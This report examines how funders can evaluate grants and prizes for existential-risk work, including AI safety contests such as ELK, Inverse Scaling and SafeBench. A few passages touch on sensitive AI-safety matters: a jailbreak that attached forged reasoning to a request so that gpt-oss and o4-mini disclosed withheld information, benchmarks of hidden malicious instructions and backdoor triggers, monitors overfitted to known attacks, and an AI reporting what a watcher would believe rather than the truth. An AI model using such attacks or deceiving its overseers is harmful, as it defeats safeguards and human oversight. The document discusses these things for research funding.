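A difference of 20 percentage points is plausible, because Open Philanthropy thought that nine of FLI's 37 projects, or 24 per cent, were both promising and unlikely to have happened without the call. A study would need 190 people to detect a difference of that size, or about 238 if a fifth of them stopped replying. FLI's 2015 round had about 75 finalists, so even a study that followed all of them could have reliably detected only a difference of around 30 points.

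Small funders would therefore have to pool their results. If each call has 15 borderline winners and 15 borderline losers, eight calls would be enough. Carnegie Corporation of New York reports that members of the nuclear consortium are already sharing data on who applied, what they proposed and how reviewers chose. These data describe selection rather than results, but they could help identify a comparison group if applicants agreed to a follow-up.

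The study would cost about $118,000, less than 1 per cent of the combined spending of four funders with $5 million a year each. Checking on each of 238 people for an hour a year would take 714 hours over three years. Two judges would each spend an hour on the work of each of the 190 who remain, which adds 380 hours. At an assumed $75 an hour, this time would cost about $82,000. Paying everyone $50 for each yearly survey would cost another $36,000.

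A funder unwilling to award grants by lottery could compare applicants just above and below its usual cutoff, as Howell did. It would often need almost three times as many people as with a lottery, because it would have to separate the effect of the money from the effect of being a slightly better applicant.

Some losers will find money elsewhere, which narrows the measured gap between them and the winners. If 40 per cent of losers do, and they then do as well as the winners, the share of losers who reach the outcome rises from 40 to 48 per cent. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, and the study needs 267 people in each group. The smaller gap is the right measure of what this funder's grants changed, because other donors would have paid for some of the work. The funder should record outside grants so that it can tell weak projects from projects that didn't need its money.

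Three years may also be too short to see whether the change lasts. In the NIH data, winners drifted back towards their old subjects after four to five years, so the funder should check everyone's current work again in year six. This would take only a few minutes per person, using public profiles and recent papers.

A near-miss study measures the effect of winning a grant, not the effect of the call itself. Losing applicants also read the call and wrote a proposal, and some will have changed direction as a result. To measure the call's effect, a funder could email it to a random half of a long list of suitable researchers and later compare what the two halves publish. The funder would need about 2,210 researchers in each half to detect a rise from 5 to 7 per cent in the share working on the subject. Emails cost almost nothing and software can search the publication records, but few subjects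 in existential risk have 4,420 suitable researchers.

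## When is a prize better than a grant?

A prize suits a funder that can't tell which applicants will succeed, because the funder doesn't have to choose a team in advance and pays only once somebody has done the work. The entrants bear the risk instead, and most of them will earn nothing.

Prizes come in several forms:

- An inducement prize pays whoever meets a target that the funder announced in advance. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a privately built craft that could fly to space twice within two weeks.
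- A recognition prize, such as a Nobel Prize, pays for past work.
- An essay or idea contest pays for the best entries, even if none is very good. Open Philanthropy offered six prizes in three tiers for essays on AI, with $50,000 for each of the top two.

An inducement prize costs little beyond the expense of running it if nobody meets the target. An essay contest nearly always pays out. A recognition prize comes too late to affect the winning work, but it may draw other people to the subject.

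### What a prize needs in order to work

Economic theory gives no general rule for choosing between prizes, grants and patents, according to *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a Rethink Priorities review for Open Philanthropy. The usual rule of thumb is that a prize works best when the goal is clear but the way to reach it is not. *AI safety prizes* (Oscar Delaney, 2026) adds that it should be hard to predict who will win and easy to verify a solution. Entrants must also be able to pay their own costs until the funder picks a winner.

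| Condition | AI alignment | Biosecurity | Nuclear policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is clear | Rarely, because researchers disagree about what would count as a solution | Often for equipment, such as a respirator with a set price and leak rate | Rarely, because the aim is usually to change how governments behave |
| The path is unclear | Yes | Often | Yes |
| The best solver is unknown | Partly, since outsiders might help with well-defined problems | Often, since the best engineer may work in another industry | Less often, since few people know the officials or the secret details |
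| Success is cheap to verify | Only for narrow tasks | Yes for equipment, no for most policy work | No, because nobody can observe a war that a policy prevented |
| Entrants can pay their own way | Yes for theory, often no for experiments on large models | Yes for established firms, often no for small laboratories | Yes for essays, no for long studies |

Whether a prize is better than a grant depends more on the type of task than on the field. Prizes suit tasks with a target that can be tested. For example, a funder could offer $500,000 for a respirator that costs under $10 to make and keeps its seal on 50 volunteers for eight hours, and any competent laboratory could run the test. It would be hard to set such a target for "better pandemic policy", so there the funder would do better to give a good team a grant.

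Public prizes carry a further risk in biosecurity, because the funder can't choose who works on them. A prize for finding ways around DNA-order screening would encourage strangers to look for them, and the losers would keep what they had learned. A grant to a team the funder has vetted is much safer.

### The entrant's sum

For someone who cares only about money, entering a contest is worth

(chance of winning × prize) − (hours × wage)

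Suppose 100 people compete for a single $100,000 prize, and each spends 40 hours on an entry. If their time is worth $50 an hour, the contest draws $200,000 of labour, and the 99 losers supply $198,000 of it unpaid. The average entrant gives up $2,000 of time for a 1 per cent chance of $100,000, which has an expected value of $1,000.

Some people have much better reasons to enter than the average suggests.

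| Entrant | Chance of winning | Hours | Wage | Expected winnings | Cost of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entrant | 1% | 40 | $50 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Specialist with a strong idea | 5% | 40 | $100 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Student, or someone in a country with lower wages | 1% | 40 | $15 | $1,000 | $600 |
| Academic who adapts a finished paper | 1% | 5 | $50 | $1,000 | $250 |

The academic has good reason to enter, but the prize may be a poor use of the funder's money because it may pay for work that already exists. The student's entry is more likely to be new. But a student who needs this month's wages for rent can't spend a week on a 1 per cent chance of winning, even if the average return is good. People with salaries, savings or an employer's permission can enter much more easily.

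An inducement prize is harder on entrants because it may have no winner. If there is a 40 per cent chance that someone meets the target, the average entrant's expected winnings fall from $1,000 to $400.

Costs also rise quickly once the work needs a laboratory or a lot of computing power. A two-year project that costs $400,000 and has a 25 per cent chance of winning needs a prize of $1.6 million to break even on average. Somebody must also put up the $400,000 in advance. An investor might do so if the result could be sold, which is plausible for a respirator but much less so for a theorem about AI. Delaney suggests combining prizes with grants, so that promising teams can afford to compete.

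Karim Lakhani, who studies contests at Harvard Business School, told the news site Xconomy in 2009 that entrants usually put in far more than they could win. He said they enter anyway because they also want status, a test of their abilities, the chance to learn from rivals, and fun. In the example, the average entrant must either value these at $1,000 or more or overestimate their chance of winning.

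Unpaid work by losing entrants can still be useful. A losing respirator may reach the market, and a losing essay may persuade someone else once its author publishes it. A contest can also reveal talent. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, Dwarkesh offered $20,000 and told entrants that his aim was to find a research collaborator to hire. An excellent runner-up might be worth more to him than the prize money. The losing work is least useful when the task matters only to the funder, or when entrants keep their methods secret and a hundred people solve the same preliminary problem separately. Delaney proposes smaller prizes for partial results, on condition that the winners share those results.

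### Medals for farm machinery

The best historical evidence comes from English farming. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939, with 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards. The society announced its prizes a year ahead and tested machines at its shows, sometimes by harvesting a field. The economists examined whether the number of British patents in a category of machinery rose when the society had offered a prize in that category.

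Over the whole century, the economists found no detectable effect on patents. But the society could have been choosing categories in which inventors were already active, which would make prizes look more effective than they were, and their effect may have changed over time. The economists therefore relied most on the years 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes through three groups of machinery on a fixed schedule. In those years, an extra medal was associated with about 8 per cent more patents, and a gold medal with 12 to 16 per cent more. Doubling the prize money added less than 1 per cent.

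Inventors didn't seem to abandon other kinds of machinery to pursue the prizes. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the competitions, perhaps because a medal showed everyone which problems mattered. Or something else may have raised patenting in those categories in the same years. The society announced only 16 gold medals in the century, so a few unusual years could strongly affect the result. Some inventors may also have delayed their patents until the show, or patented machines they would otherwise have left unprotected.

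The prize money was only about a third of the sale price of one winning machine. (Rethink Priorities describes it as a third of the development cost, which would make the prizes much larger than they were.) Winners gained mainly from advertising, since farmers trusted the society's approval. A medal from a new AI safety fund might similarly help a young researcher get a job, if employers respected the judges.

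Good judging was expensive. An 1878 estimate put the cost of the trials at £2,000 a year, while the society's cash awards averaged about £150 a show over the century, in 1871 prices. The judges were also willing to withhold a prize when no entry worked well enough, as they did in 1877 with a gold medal for a machine to bind sheaves of corn. They awarded it the following year to an improved model.

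### How many people should enter?

More entrants bring more ideas, but each entrant has a smaller chance of winning and so less reason to try hard. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both effects on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve problems in 75 minutes. The site divided entrants into rooms of up to 20 people, who could see each other's ratings. Rooms with the same problem had different numbers of competitors because some people signed up but didn't appear.

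Across 9,661 contests, each extra competitor lowered the average score in a room by about 5 points, from a typical 283. The best score hardly changed. The result depended on the kind of problem:

| Type of problem | Change in average score per extra competitor | Change in best score per extra competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Draws on one area of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Draws on several areas | −2.3 | +2.2 |

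A problem in one area usually has a standard method, so an extra competitor does little except discourage the others. For most questions about existential risk, nobody knows which approach will work, and an extra competitor may be the one who finds it. This favours open entry if the funder needs only one excellent answer.

The gain is small, though, and 99 per cent of the rooms held between 15 and 20 people. The study can't show what happens when a contest grows from 20 entrants to 500, or when entrants can drop out after a week instead of staying for 75 minutes.

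In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti studied 2,775 contestants in 755 programming contests with random assignment. Most did worse as the number of rivals rose, but the most skilled did better. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* suggests that this is because a larger field is likely to contain a better rival, so an expert who could have won easily has to work harder. Open entry may therefore discourage mediocre entrants most, which a funder looking for the single best answer can accept.

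### Money, medals and the number of prizes

Some studies in the Rethink Priorities review found that cash prizes increased innovation, while others found that medals did more. The review concluded that the amount of cash is only weakly related to results, and advised funders to put more effort into prestige. Only about a third of TopCoder's contests had cash prizes, and the company's managers saw little difference in performance between those and the rest.

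Making a prize prestigious costs money. James English, whom the consultancy McKinsey interviewed for a report on prizes, thought that a $50,000 prize might cost $500,000 a year or more to run properly, including publicity and administration; $500,000 is a tenth of a $5 million budget. A small funder could instead attach its prize to a conference or learned society that researchers already respect.

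Splitting the prize money changes who is willing to enter. Ten prizes of $10,000 give the average entrant in the earlier example the same expected $1,000 as one prize of $100,000, but raise the chance of winning something from 1 to 10 per cent. In the farm competitions, doubling the number of cash prizes in a category was associated with 23 per cent more entrants, but a higher average prize value did not attract more.

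A single large prize may produce bolder work. The review describes a software contest with 184 participants in which a winner-takes-all prize led to more novel entries than several smaller prizes did. An analysis of 260 online contests, together with an experiment, found the same for one-off contests. In a series of contests, however, people who won nothing in the first put less effort into the next. A funder that plans to run a contest every year therefore has good reason to reward several entrants.

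The evidence for recognition prizes is surprisingly strong. One study in the review, covering 405 prizes and about 11,000 topics, compared topics whose researchers had won prizes with similar topics whose researchers had not. In the five to ten years after a prize, the winning topics had 40 per cent more publications and 37 per cent more newcomers than the others. Prize committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to grow, and matching topics on their past can't fully rule that out. Another study found that a prize can draw attention away from researchers doing similar work. Still, for a funder trying to build up a neglected field, an annual award for the best paper is cheap enough to be worth testing.

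### Famous successes and forgotten failures

Supporters of prizes often point to how much entrants spend. Teams competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize spent more than $100 million, and Kudymowa and colleagues guess that large inducement prizes typically attract two to ten times their value in private money. They had not checked the underlying figures, which vary widely. For the Ansari prize, two sources in their review give ratios of 10 to 1 and 40 to 1. Researchers are also less likely to have studied spending on prizes that attracted nobody.

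A high ratio of entrants' spending to prize money is good for the sponsor, but the entrants bear the cost. If the teams build ten similar rockets and nine have no further use, most of the spending beyond the prize is wasted.

Lists of famous prizes have the same bias towards success. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022) is based on 10 to 12 hours of research and is explicitly incomplete. Most of the finished competitions in its summary table ended in an award, and none is listed as a failure. The table leaves out the $30 million Google Lunar X Prize, which expired without a winner. It counts the British government's prize for finding longitude at sea as awarded, although the clockmaker John Harrison, who solved the problem in the 1750s, waited until 1773 for partial payment after a bitter dispute over the rules.

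In *Inventing Prizes*, Khan warns that the historical anecdotes used to argue for prizes may be misleading. Her research covers Britain, France and the United States. According to the Rethink Priorities review, she found that sponsors never awarded most of the prizes they offered, judges were often inconsistent, and many of the organisations eventually lost faith in prizes.

Prizes can also attract the wrong inventions. *Prestige and Profit* examines several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts, which for a time refused to reward patented inventions. Inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually took out a patent and ignored the prize. Many results in AI safety have no buyer, so this problem may be milder there. But AI companies pay very high salaries, and a researcher who earns one may see little point in competing for $50,000.

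### The 2026 case for AI safety prizes

Delaney thinks prizes suit the new donors whose wealth comes from AI companies. If their investments grow quickly, $1 million set aside now might fund a $2 million prize later. A commenter on his post replied that this helps only if the donor expects higher returns than the entrants do. An entrant who could also double their money in a year would value a $2 million prize next year no more than $1 million today. Researchers without savings can't earn such returns, so the donor may gain from waiting, but these researchers are also the least able to work unpaid in the meantime.

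A prize can also give researchers some independence from AI company money if outside judges apply clear criteria. Entrants still have to trust that the prize will be paid. After the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, they have reason to ask whether the money is held in a separate account or depends on a share price.

Delaney is most hopeful about hardware for checking what data centres do. One possible target is a device that lets a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones. A funder could reward a working prototype or promise to buy a set number of devices at a fixed price. Engineers could write a detailed specification, and independent testers could try to defeat the device.

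AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, is partly suited to a prize. A funder could ask for a weak model that catches a stronger one's harmful actions with a given reliability and within a given computing budget. However, a team may train its monitor to recognise the particular attacks in the test, and the monitor may then miss new ones. To guard against this, the funder would need to keep some attacks secret and ask another team to invent more after entries close.

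Prizes can also work for some problems in interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI models. In one $50,000 competition, entrants had to find a trigger that the organisers had hidden in a model, so the organisers already knew the answer. But Delaney warns that such targets can quickly become outdated, because the field may have moved to other methods a year later. He thinks prizes are poorly suited to AI policy because people disagree about what makes a good policy project.

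### A billion-dollar prize for alignment

The most ambitious proposal is a prize of up to $1 billion for solving a central problem in AI alignment. The FTX Future Fund and Holden Karnofsky explored the idea of a very large prize. In autumn 2022, a researcher at Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours examining it and mildly favoured it, but only if someone could run it exceptionally well.

He estimated the prize's cost per hour of research by comparing it with the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven mathematical problems. He assumed that those prizes had attracted 7 million hours of work over about 20 years, and that a reasonably successful alignment prize would attract a fortieth as much.

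| Scenario | Hours attracted | Cost per hour, $1 billion prize | Cost per hour, $100 million prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling success | 175,000 | $5,700 | $570 |
| Great success (5% chance) | 1,750,000 | $570 | $57 |

The right-hand column is based on the assumption that a prize a tenth the size would attract as many hours, which he thought fairly plausible for middling success. The estimate of 7 million hours is shaky because it is a guess of 1 million hours for one problem, multiplied by seven. He later accepted that the Millennium Prizes also have a prestige among mathematicians that a new prize would lack.

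However, these costs assume that the funder pays out the prize. If a $100 million prize with middling success had only a 10 per cent chance of being won, the expected cost would be $57 an hour instead of $570. The funder would still have to keep the full $100 million available, and might spend heavily on publicity and judging.

The main objection is that nobody has written a suitable question. The Future Fund's ideas included working out everything that happens inside a medium-sized neural network, and making an image-recognition system almost impossible to fool without lowering its accuracy. Judges could probably check both, but solving either might do little to make a much more powerful AI system safe. "Solve alignment" describes what the funder wants, but an outsider wouldn't know what counts as winning. Someone deciding whether to spend two years on the problem will want a better test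 than the approval of five researchers.

A badly chosen target could also do harm by leading talented people to make AI more capable without making it safer, or by pulling existing safety researchers away from better work. A prize that looked frivolous could damage the whole field's reputation. The Rethink Priorities study suggests going ahead only if nearly all alignment researchers accept the question, the intended entrants like it, and a determined sceptic has tried to find fault with it. That standard is very demanding in a field with so much disagreement. Several $10 million prizes on narrower problems would be easier to correct if one went wrong.

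### When AI writes the entries

AI makes many prize entries much quicker to produce. If money is the only motive and all entrants are equally strong, a $100,000 prize can attract up to 50 people who each spend 40 hours at $50 an hour. If AI cuts the work to four hours, the prize can attract up to 500, ignoring the cost of the AI. The entrants' time is still worth $100,000 in total, so AI increases the number of entries without reducing the total amount of unpaid work.

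When a prize attracts more entries, judges have more to read. If two judges each spend half an hour on every entry, an increase from 50 entries to 500 raises their combined work from 50 hours to 500. At $100 an hour, judging 500 entries would cost $50,000, half as much as the $100,000 prize.

People who do the work themselves also face worse odds. With 500 entrants, the average chance of winning is 0.2 per cent. Somebody who still spends 40 hours on an entry needs a 2 per cent chance to break even, so it must be ten times as likely to win as the average one. Some experts could manage that, but others would reasonably decide not to enter.

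The number of new ideas may not rise in proportion to the number of entries. If each entry independently had a 1 per cent chance of being excellent, 50 entries would give a 39 per cent chance of at least one excellent entry, and 500 would give over 99 per cent. But if most entrants put the same question to the same few models, 500 entries might contain only about 50 different attempts. The chance would then still be around 39 per cent, but the judges would have to read ten times as many entries.

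AI can do some of the reading. A model could remove entries that break the rules, group near-identical ones and send the best 50 to human judges. Entrants would soon learn to write for the model, so the judges should also read a random sample of what it rejected. Delaney suggests funders could delay judging until better AI is available, which would save experts' time now. But entrants would have to wait longer for any prize money and have little idea what the eventual judge would value.

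An older remedy is to charge for entry. The Royal Agricultural Society charged non-members five shillings and refunded the fee if their machine was genuinely new, even if it didn't work. A modern funder could take a small deposit on the same terms and waive it for people who can't afford it.

These difficulties mostly disappear when a computer can check the answer, as with a formal mathematical proof or a model's hidden trigger. Checking five thousand wrong answers then costs the funder almost nothing. But the funder should first spend a few thousand dollars having AI attempt the problem, since AI may solve it without a prize. Physical devices such as respirators remain better suited to prizes, because AI can help with the design but somebody still has to build and test one.

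## What have existential-risk contests produced?

A funder may run a contest to get answers, such as a data set, a security test or an argument that changes its plans. It may also want to bring people into the field or draw attention to a neglected problem. The table covers the best-known contests on AI and global risk up to 2025.

| Contest | Task | Prize money | Entries | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
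| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–19 | Offer any useful idea for AI alignment | $60,000 paid | About 99 | 17 |
| New Shape Prize, 2018 | Design better ways to govern global risks | $1.8 million paid | 2,702 | 3 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), 2022 | Train an AI system to report what it knows | $274,000 paid | 197 | 32 prizes, 24 honourable mentions |
| FLI worldbuilding contest, 2022 | Describe a good world with advanced AI in 2045 | Up to $100,000 offered | 144 | Several |
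| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | Find tasks that larger language models do worse | $55,000 paid, $250,000 offered | 99 | 11 |
| Future Fund worldview prize, 2022 | Change the fund's views on AI | $15,000 to $1.5 million a prize offered, none paid | Cancelled | 0 |
| Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | Challenge the funder's views on AI | $225,000 paid | 135 | 6 |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | Build tests of AI safety | $250,000 paid | Nearly 100 | 8 |
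| Kaggle challenge on gpt-oss, 2025 | Find new flaws in an OpenAI model | $500,000 offered | Over 600 | 15 teams presented |

Five of the AI contests have complete figures: the AI Alignment Prize, ELK, Inverse Scaling, AI Worldviews and SafeBench. Together they paid out $864,000 and received about 630 entries, which is roughly $1,400 per entry, not counting the organisers' time.

### Why the AI Alignment Prize ran out of entrants

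Paul Christiano paid for the AI Alignment Prize, which accepted almost any technical, philosophical or strategic idea for making AI systems behave as people intend. The organisers had planned to give away $5,000 in the first round but tripled that after receiving more entries than they had hoped for (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*). Mowshowitz and Slepnev raised the second pool as well, but the third round drew only 12 participants.

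| Round | Entries | Awards | Paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | About $375 |
| January–April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

(The rounds add up to $60,000, although *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, a summary on LessWrong, puts the total at $50,000.)

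The average payout per entry rose more than fivefold as competition fell, which should have drawn some people back if they had entered mainly for the money. Entrants couldn't see how many rivals they had until afterwards, so some may not have noticed. One of the organisers had a different explanation. He wrote that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that prestige was the stronger attraction. Prestige depends partly on how many people take part, so each weak round made the next one less attractive. He also admitted that he didn't enjoy running a project that wasn't growing.

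Several readers who had considered entering gave another reason: the winning entries looked so polished that they doubted they could compete, especially against people paid to do the same work. One proposed splitting the prize into a prestigious award for the best research and regular small payments for people without funding. The organisers came to think that beginners need gradual rewards more than a single large prize.

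Some of the winning entries led to further research. Scott Garrabrant's "Goodhart Taxonomy" classifies the ways a measure stops being useful once somebody tries to maximise it, and he and David Manheim later turned it into a paper. Alexander Turner proposed limiting an AI system's side effects by penalising it for changing how well it could pursue other goals. He developed this into published research and later joined Google DeepMind. If the prize caused these results, they are good for $60,000.

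### The ELK contest and its search for staff

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021, set a much narrower problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and someone might tamper with a camera so that the diamond appears safe after a thief has taken it. The system may have the information to tell that the picture is false, but people can train it only on questions about cases they understand themselves. That training might teach it to report the truth or to say what a person watching the camera would believe. Both habits earn the same reward as long as the case is simple enough for people to check.

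In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 to $50,000 for each successful strategy for training an AI to answer truthfully. A proposal could succeed by getting past the counterexamples ARC had already described, so a prize did not mean that anyone had solved the problem. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, so more than a quarter of the proposals earned money.

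One participant who could not accept prize money spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have won $15,000. That is $500 to $750 an hour, far more than the average contest entrant can expect. But the participant did not think the proposals were a substantial advance on the problem.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was still working on ELK several years later. Its job advertisement, *Researcher (expression of interest)*, describes an approach based on formalising the kind of rough reasoning that could predict how a neural network behaves. It lists several papers from that work, two of them accepted at conferences in 2025.

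However, Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that the contest existed mostly to find researchers for ARC, which then consisted of two people. A shortage of solutions therefore didn't mean that it had failed at its main aim. ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they thought they needed more experience. A prize let them try the work in private and let ARC see how they reasoned. We can't judge from the number of proposals and prizes whether ARC found the people it wanted.

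### What larger models did to the Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models usually improve as they get larger and are trained on more data. The Inverse Scaling Prize, run with the AI safety group FAR AI, was a contest to find tasks where this makes them worse. One winning task was to write a saying that began "Absence makes the heart grow" and ended in "heavy". Small models often did so, while larger ones were more likely to write "fonder" because they had memorised the proverb better.

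The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize tested entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that entrants couldn't pick examples to suit the quirks of public ones. They also paid people to answer a sample from each winning task, because better models would look worse if wrong answers were marked as right. These checks missed some faults. A reader of *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* noticed that the right answer in one logic task seemed always to be "yes", so a model could score perfectly by agreeing with everything.

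The judges gave 11 third prizes of $5,000 but awarded none of the five second prizes or the $100,000 grand prize. According to *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), many tasks showed the effect but none made a compelling case that it would cause serious harm in practice. Winners received 22 per cent of the advertised money, a total close to the $49,500 that Open Philanthropy gave FAR AI to support the contest. The low payout saved the sponsors money, but an entrant who had assumed that the whole pool would be paid would have overestimated the average return more than fourfold.

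Most of these findings soon failed to hold for a larger model. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the original tests, on all 11 tasks. As model size increased, performance still fell steadily on four tasks, but it fell and then recovered on six and improved throughout on one. Adding one worked example to the prompt removed the steady decline on those four.

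On several tasks where performance recovered, the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest, or no better than chance. GPT-4 later did well on three of the five tasks for which the organisers had results, but it still corrected a spelling mistake it had been told to copy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tried nine of the tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, and found that longer reasoning usually helped or made no difference.

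Most of the winning entries were wrong about how larger models would fail, but they were much more useful as a research tool. McKenzie and colleagues credit the tasks with helping to reveal that a trend can reverse as models grow, which makes it risky to predict a large model's behaviour from small ones. Researchers also kept looking for the effect elsewhere. The 2025 study built new tasks on which longer reasoning made models perform worse. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse on 7.7 per cent of the benchmark problems it examined, and traced this to prompting rather than a lack of ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still uses a task from the $55,000 prize to explain the idea four years later.

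### Did any essay change a funder's mind?

Two months before it collapsed, the FTX Future Fund announced the largest essay prize in the field, offering up to $1.5 million for work that changed the fund's basic assumptions about AI. After the collapse, Nick Beckstead, who had led the fund, added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that the prizes would very probably go unpaid. *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced* is by an entrant who had already spent a couple of weeks on research and had planned five more. At 40 hours a week and $50 an hour, those seven weeks would be worth $14,000.

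Open Philanthropy then ran its own contest, partly so that this effort would not be wasted. Its prizes totaled $225,000, less than a sixth of the Future Fund's top prize. Entrants had to address when transformative AI might arrive or how likely it was to cause a catastrophe.

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners, who mostly argued that Open Philanthropy was too worried about AI or expected advanced AI too soon. One of the two $50,000 essays argued that if investors expected AI to bring explosive growth or extinction within 30 years, they would have less reason to save, and long-term real interest rates would be high. It found that rates were not high. The other argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI system's abilities to suddenly outgrow its training. A third essay put the chance that an AI system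 would deceive its developers by default at under 1 per cent.

The contest doesn't seem to have changed the funder's views much. Schukraft, who ran it for Open Philanthropy, said afterwards that he would not describe the entries as collectively "moving our views a ton", even among the staff who judged them. The organisation's successor has since greatly increased its spending on AI risk. An essay can still be useful if it clarifies a disagreement, and the judges rewarded some entries for clearly stating conclusions that the judges themselves rejected. But the judges could have measured the entries' effect on their views more directly by writing down their own estimates before and after reading.

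Open Philanthropy apparently gave more weight to one large organised study from outside the contest than to the 135 essays entered. It gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 for its report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Schukraft called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The tournament had ended five months before the contest opened, and Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research.

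The results also depended heavily on who the judges were. Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. This is a problem for any essay prize, but especially when a funder is judging arguments against its own views.

### Safety tests and hidden triggers

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, ran the SafeBench contest to encourage new benchmarks. It gave three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000 in April 2025. One of the top winners, Cybench, measures whether AI agents can solve problems from hacking competitions. Another, AgentDojo, measures whether an agent that reads emails and web pages will obey malicious instructions hidden in them. The third, BackdoorLLM, tests defences against hidden triggers in language models.

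At least two of these tests have been used in practice. American government testers used Cybench and AgentDojo, and AI developers have reported Cybench scores when releasing new models. By 2026 the strongest models could solve nearly all of Cybench's tasks, so it no longer distinguished them well. This normally happens to benchmarks, and a test that is useful for only two years may still have been worth $50,000. However, both tests were public in 2024, and the government testers had adopted them before the judges announced the winners. Most of the tests' use therefore can't be credited to SafeBench, although it was good at recognising useful work.

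OpenAI ran a challenge on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, to find flaws in gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download. Durner describes in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* how one team invented a policy, wrote it to look like the model's own reasoning and attached it to a request. The model then treated the forged reasoning as its own and gave out information it should have withheld. The attack also worked on o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Durner was one of the presenters and so not a neutral observer, but developers can act on an attack they can reproduce.

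The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh ran the hidden-trigger contest that Delaney cites. They had planted the trigger themselves, so they learned nothing from the answer. Such a contest can produce a better method for finding triggers, but the organisers get it only if entrants explain how they did it.

### Governance, pandemics and nuclear war

The largest contest in the table, run by a Swedish charity called the Global Challenges Foundation, produced the least visible change. In 2016 the foundation invited new models of international cooperation for managing global catastrophic risks and announced prizes totalling $5 million. It received 2,702 entries from 122 countries, and in May 2018 it gave $600,000 to each of three winners. One proposed reforming the United Nations and giving it stronger powers to enforce international law. Another proposed that the UN hand over much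 of its work to other bodies, and the third suggested using AI to support public deliberation across borders.

The first proposal became a book, *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, which Cambridge University Press published in 2020. Governments have not adopted any of the three models. This is a weak test of the ideas, because no essay could be expected to change the UN in eight years. But it illustrates how little a prize can do when success depends on governments. The $1.8 million would have paid twelve specialists for a year at $150,000 each.

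The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran a worldbuilding contest with a more modest aim. Teams described a 2045 in which advanced AI existed and life was going well, using a timeline, short stories and a piece of art or other media. FLI then made a podcast series about some of the winning worlds. The entries can't usefully be judged right or wrong, so the contest should be judged by whether they gave people a clearer idea of what they want from AI, which nobody seems to have measured.

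Few comparable contests exist in biosecurity, and there seem to be almost none on nuclear war. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, holds a competition for young biosecurity researchers, but its main rewards are publication and a trip to an international meeting. The closest large cash prize came during the Covid-19 pandemic, when XPRIZE offered $1 million to people aged 15 to 24 for better face masks. A team from Arizona State University won the first prize of $500,000. The contest sought an everyday mask that people would be willing to wear, which is a much lower standard than a respirator for an engineered pandemic. Still, it shows that a sponsor can run an open contest on pandemic defence without inviting dangerous research.

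### A cost model of the Trojan Detection Challenge

A contest that yields no important answer could still be worth its cost if it changed what entrants worked on afterwards. The Center for AI Safety tried to estimate this benefit for its Trojan Detection Challenge, a $50,000 contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only in response to a certain trigger.

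Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of full-time work, done now, by an average research scientist on making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them. For each participant, the model calculates

research years = type of researcher × ability × the sum over a career of (time spent on research × relevance × productivity × discount for delay × chance of still working in AI)

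It does this with and without the programme, and counts the difference as the benefit. The table compares the contest with a social event and a workshop at the same conference, and with paying one researcher directly.

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
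| Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Imagined contest on a more relevant topic | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| One scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The contest comes out more than twice as cost-effective as the scientist, and the social event about 75 times as cost-effective as the contest. Both results depend on a few guesses.

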